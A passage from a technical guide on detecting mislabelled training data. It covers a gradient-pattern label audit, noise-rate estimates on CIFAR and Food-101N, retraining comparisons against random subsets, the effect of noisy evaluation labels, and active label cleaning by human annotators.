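If a filter flags 10% of a dataset and 85% of the flagged labels are wrong, it has found errors in 8.5% of the dataset. If it finds 80% of real errors, as it did with planted ones, the dataset's noise rate is about 10.6%. If it finds only half of the real errors, the noise rate is 17%.

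The label audit by Li and colleagues, from November 2026, is another way to estimate the noise rate, and it works on a network that has already memorised its labels. Suppose the network has memorised "frog" for a picture of a truck. The loss is nearly zero, so further training on the picture would barely change the network. The audit ignores the size of that change and looks at how it is distributed over the parameters. If g(y) is the gradient, the list of changes that training with label y would push for, the pattern is

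q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of the absolute values in g(y)).

A gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and one a hundred times smaller both give the pattern (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because the pattern consists of absolute values scaled to sum to 1. Li and colleagues showed that the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the label. Memorisation drives this factor towards zero, but the scaling cancels it out of the pattern.

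The audit then compares labels in four steps:

1. Compute each example's pattern under its given label, and average the patterns for each class.
2. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
3. Compute the pattern again with that class as the label.
4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits its class better than the old pattern fits the given class. "Fit" here means similarity to the class's own average minus similarity to the nearest other average.

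When the truck image is labelled "frog", its pattern resembles neither those of frogs nor those of other trucks, because the image shows a truck but the label pushes the network towards "frog". When it is labelled "truck", its pattern resembles those of the other trucks. The method needs no threshold and takes 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images.

On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the audit separated right labels from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.954 for two networks that had memorised the labels. Using the loss instead gave AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.741. The next table gives estimates of the noise rate for one of the networks.

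| Labels | Truly wrong | Audit after 2 passes | Audit after 40 passes | Predictions that differ from the label, after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, human, mild | 8.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, human, worst | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, human | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues treat the audit's estimate of the noise rate as a lower bound once the model has memorised its training labels, because nearly every label the audit flags is wrong but it misses many wrong labels that look plausible. On CIFAR-100, it found 28% of the human errors that named a closely related class and 54% of the other human errors. Confident learning's estimates averaged 93% of the true noise rate, compared with 74% for the audit, but it needed four more training runs and more of its flags were false alarms.

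The audit is much less reliable for text. In five runs on pairs of questions with 38.8% of labels wrong, one language model gave estimates of 2.3%, 46.7%, 39.2%, 3.6% and 33.8%. Two of these exceed the true rate, so the estimate isn't always a lower bound.

Li and colleagues also tested estimates of the noise rate based on held-out examples, such as the share whose prediction differs from the given label. On CIFAR-10, this share was at most 3.9 points too high. After they added moderate pixel noise to the held-out images, it was 13 to 19 points too high on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 46 points too high on CIFAR-100. Confident learning's estimate shifted by up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 points on CIFAR-100. The training labels had not changed, but the network made more mistakes on the noisy images, and each mistake looked like a wrong label. For the same reason, the share of examples that fail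 a consistency test is not an estimate of the noise rate.

### Comparing classes and subgroups

The share of examples a filter keeps in each class is hard to interpret because some classes have more wrong labels than others. In the document collection that Larson and Leach reviewed, 31.3% of "letter" labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% of "resume" labels. A perfect filter would therefore keep 68.7% of the letters and 98.5% of the resumes. A low share is a reason to inspect a class, but it indicates a fault in the filter only if the dropped labels turn out to be right.

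If a rare class accounts for 100 of 5,000 dropped examples, a random sample of 200 drops will contain only about four from that class. Inspecting 30 dropped examples from each class with low retention is more informative.

A filter can also keep too many labels. In the part of Clothing1M that Pickler and colleagues used, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better on that class than flagging labels at random.

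The same comparison should cover groups within classes, such as patients from different hospitals or photographs from different cameras. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) used data about whether defendants reoffended to test a method that keeps low-loss examples. The method raised accuracy but worsened two measures of fairness between men and women.

### Retraining on three datasets

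Comparing the filtered set with the full set shows whether filtering helped. Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of the same size shows whether it helped because of which examples the filter removed. Li and colleagues made both comparisons with their audit.

| Labels | Removed | Full set | Filtered set | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human, worst | 29.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
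| CIFAR-100, human | 20.6% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| Food-101N | 14.2% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 1.2% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.9% |

In the first row, removing random examples raised accuracy by almost a point, possibly because the shorter training left less time for memorisation. Without the random subset for comparison, a reader would have attributed that gain to the filter.

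If the filter changes the class balance, training on a second random subset with the filtered set's balance can show how much that change affects the results. All runs should use the same settings and be repeated from several starting points. The size of the test set also limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. With 1,000 test images and 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so a half-point gain could easily be chance.

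### Wrong labels in the evaluation set

Retraining is only as informative as the labels used to score it. If a share e of these labels is wrong at random, a network with true accuracy a on K classes will have a measured accuracy of

(1 − e) × a + (e / (K − 1)) × (1 − a).

With ten classes and 40% label noise, a true gain of 5 points appears as 2.8. The smaller gain is easier to miss, but the better network still tends to score higher.

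Labelling errors that depend on the image can make a worse network score higher on the validation set. Suppose annotators gave 30 of 100 trucks in the validation set the label "automobile", and made the same mistake in the training set. A network that recognises every truck scores 70% on these images, while one that has learned the annotators' mistake scores 100%. A filter that removes the mistake from the training data would therefore appear to do harm, and a filter that discards the correctly labelled trucks that look like cars would appear to help.

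*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 images with 40% wrong labels, comparing co-teaching with a network first trained on unlabeled images. The values in the last column come from applying the formula above to the true accuracy.

| Errors | Network | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Expected if errors are random |
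|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Dependent on the image | Co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 43.3% |
| Dependent on the image | Pre-trained without labels | 65.8% | 46.5% | 41.0% |

The pre-trained network was 4 points worse than co-teaching but scored higher on the original validation labels, because it reproduced more of the wrong ones. Relabelling the most suspicious 10% of the validation images made the scores equal, and relabelling 20% put co-teaching ahead by 0.6 points. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels.

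Papers disagree on whether noisy validation labels are good enough for choosing between models. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy set is reliable. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best model on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best on clean ones only if the noise is symmetric. In one of its examples, where the errors were between pairs of classes, choosing a decision tree by noisy accuracy lowered true accuracy by 18%. Human errors are rarely symmetric, so a few hundred carefully checked labels are more useful here than thousands of unchecked ones.

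Duplicates can also produce a false gain. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of their test documents had a near-copy in the training set. If both copies have the same wrong label, a model that memorises the label gets a higher test score.

The final test set should not be used to choose thresholds, even if its labels are perfect. If a team tried 20 equally good thresholds and scored each on 1,000 test images, the highest score would be about 1.8 points above the true accuracy by chance alone, assuming the scores varied independently. The real effect is smaller because the networks are scored on the same images, but the bias is always upward. Thresholds should be set on separate examples, and a small number can be enough. When Pickler and colleagues tuned the averaged margin on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, knowing which labels were wrong, the share of errors it missed fell from 7.2%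 to 5.9%. Using 10% of the images gave no further improvement.

### Sending doubtful examples to people

A filter can pass its doubtful cases to annotators instead of deciding them itself. Bernhardt and colleagues call this *active label cleaning*. They rank examples by

priority = (loss on the given label) − (entropy of the prediction),

where entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Suppose a picture labelled "frog" gets probabilities of 0.90 for truck, 0.05 for frog and 0.05 for ship. The loss is 3.00 and the entropy 0.39, so the priority is 2.60. A picture labelled "automobile" with 0.50 for truck, 0.45 for automobile and 0.05 for ship has a priority of −0.06. The clear error goes first because annotators can settle it quickly, while an ambiguous picture may need many votes. Each selected example gets new labels until one class has a majority.

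Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this using CIFAR-10 images with labels from about 50 people each, and chest X-rays that radiologists had re-examined. To make 90% of the labels correct, random review needed 2.5 times as many annotations as ranking with an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 images, and 3 times as many on the X-rays. The best ranking was up to 4 times as efficient as random review. In another test, with 30% of the labels wrong, relabelling about a third of the training images raised accuracy from 64.1% to 70.9%, compared with 73.6% for entirely clean labels.

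The ranking depends on a network trained on the noisy labels, so mistakes the network has learned to repeat rank low. The document pages labelled "advertisement" would be near the bottom of the list. Part of the annotation budget should therefore go to randomly chosen examples from the kept set.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking one annotator several times can work as well as asking several people. If the annotator is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, three wrong answers in a row would happen once in a thousand cases. But the mistakes aren't independent when they come from a false belief. An annotator who believes that a sidewinder is a horned viper will give the same wrong answer every time.

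It is also unclear whether annotators should see the model's prediction. In *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning*, annotators saw it, and accuracy on a text task rose from 83.3% to 93.8% after two rounds of corrections. No group worked without the prediction, so we can't tell whether it helped annotators or merely persuaded them to agree with it. An audit is meant to find the model's mistakes, so hiding both the prediction and the filter's decision is safer.
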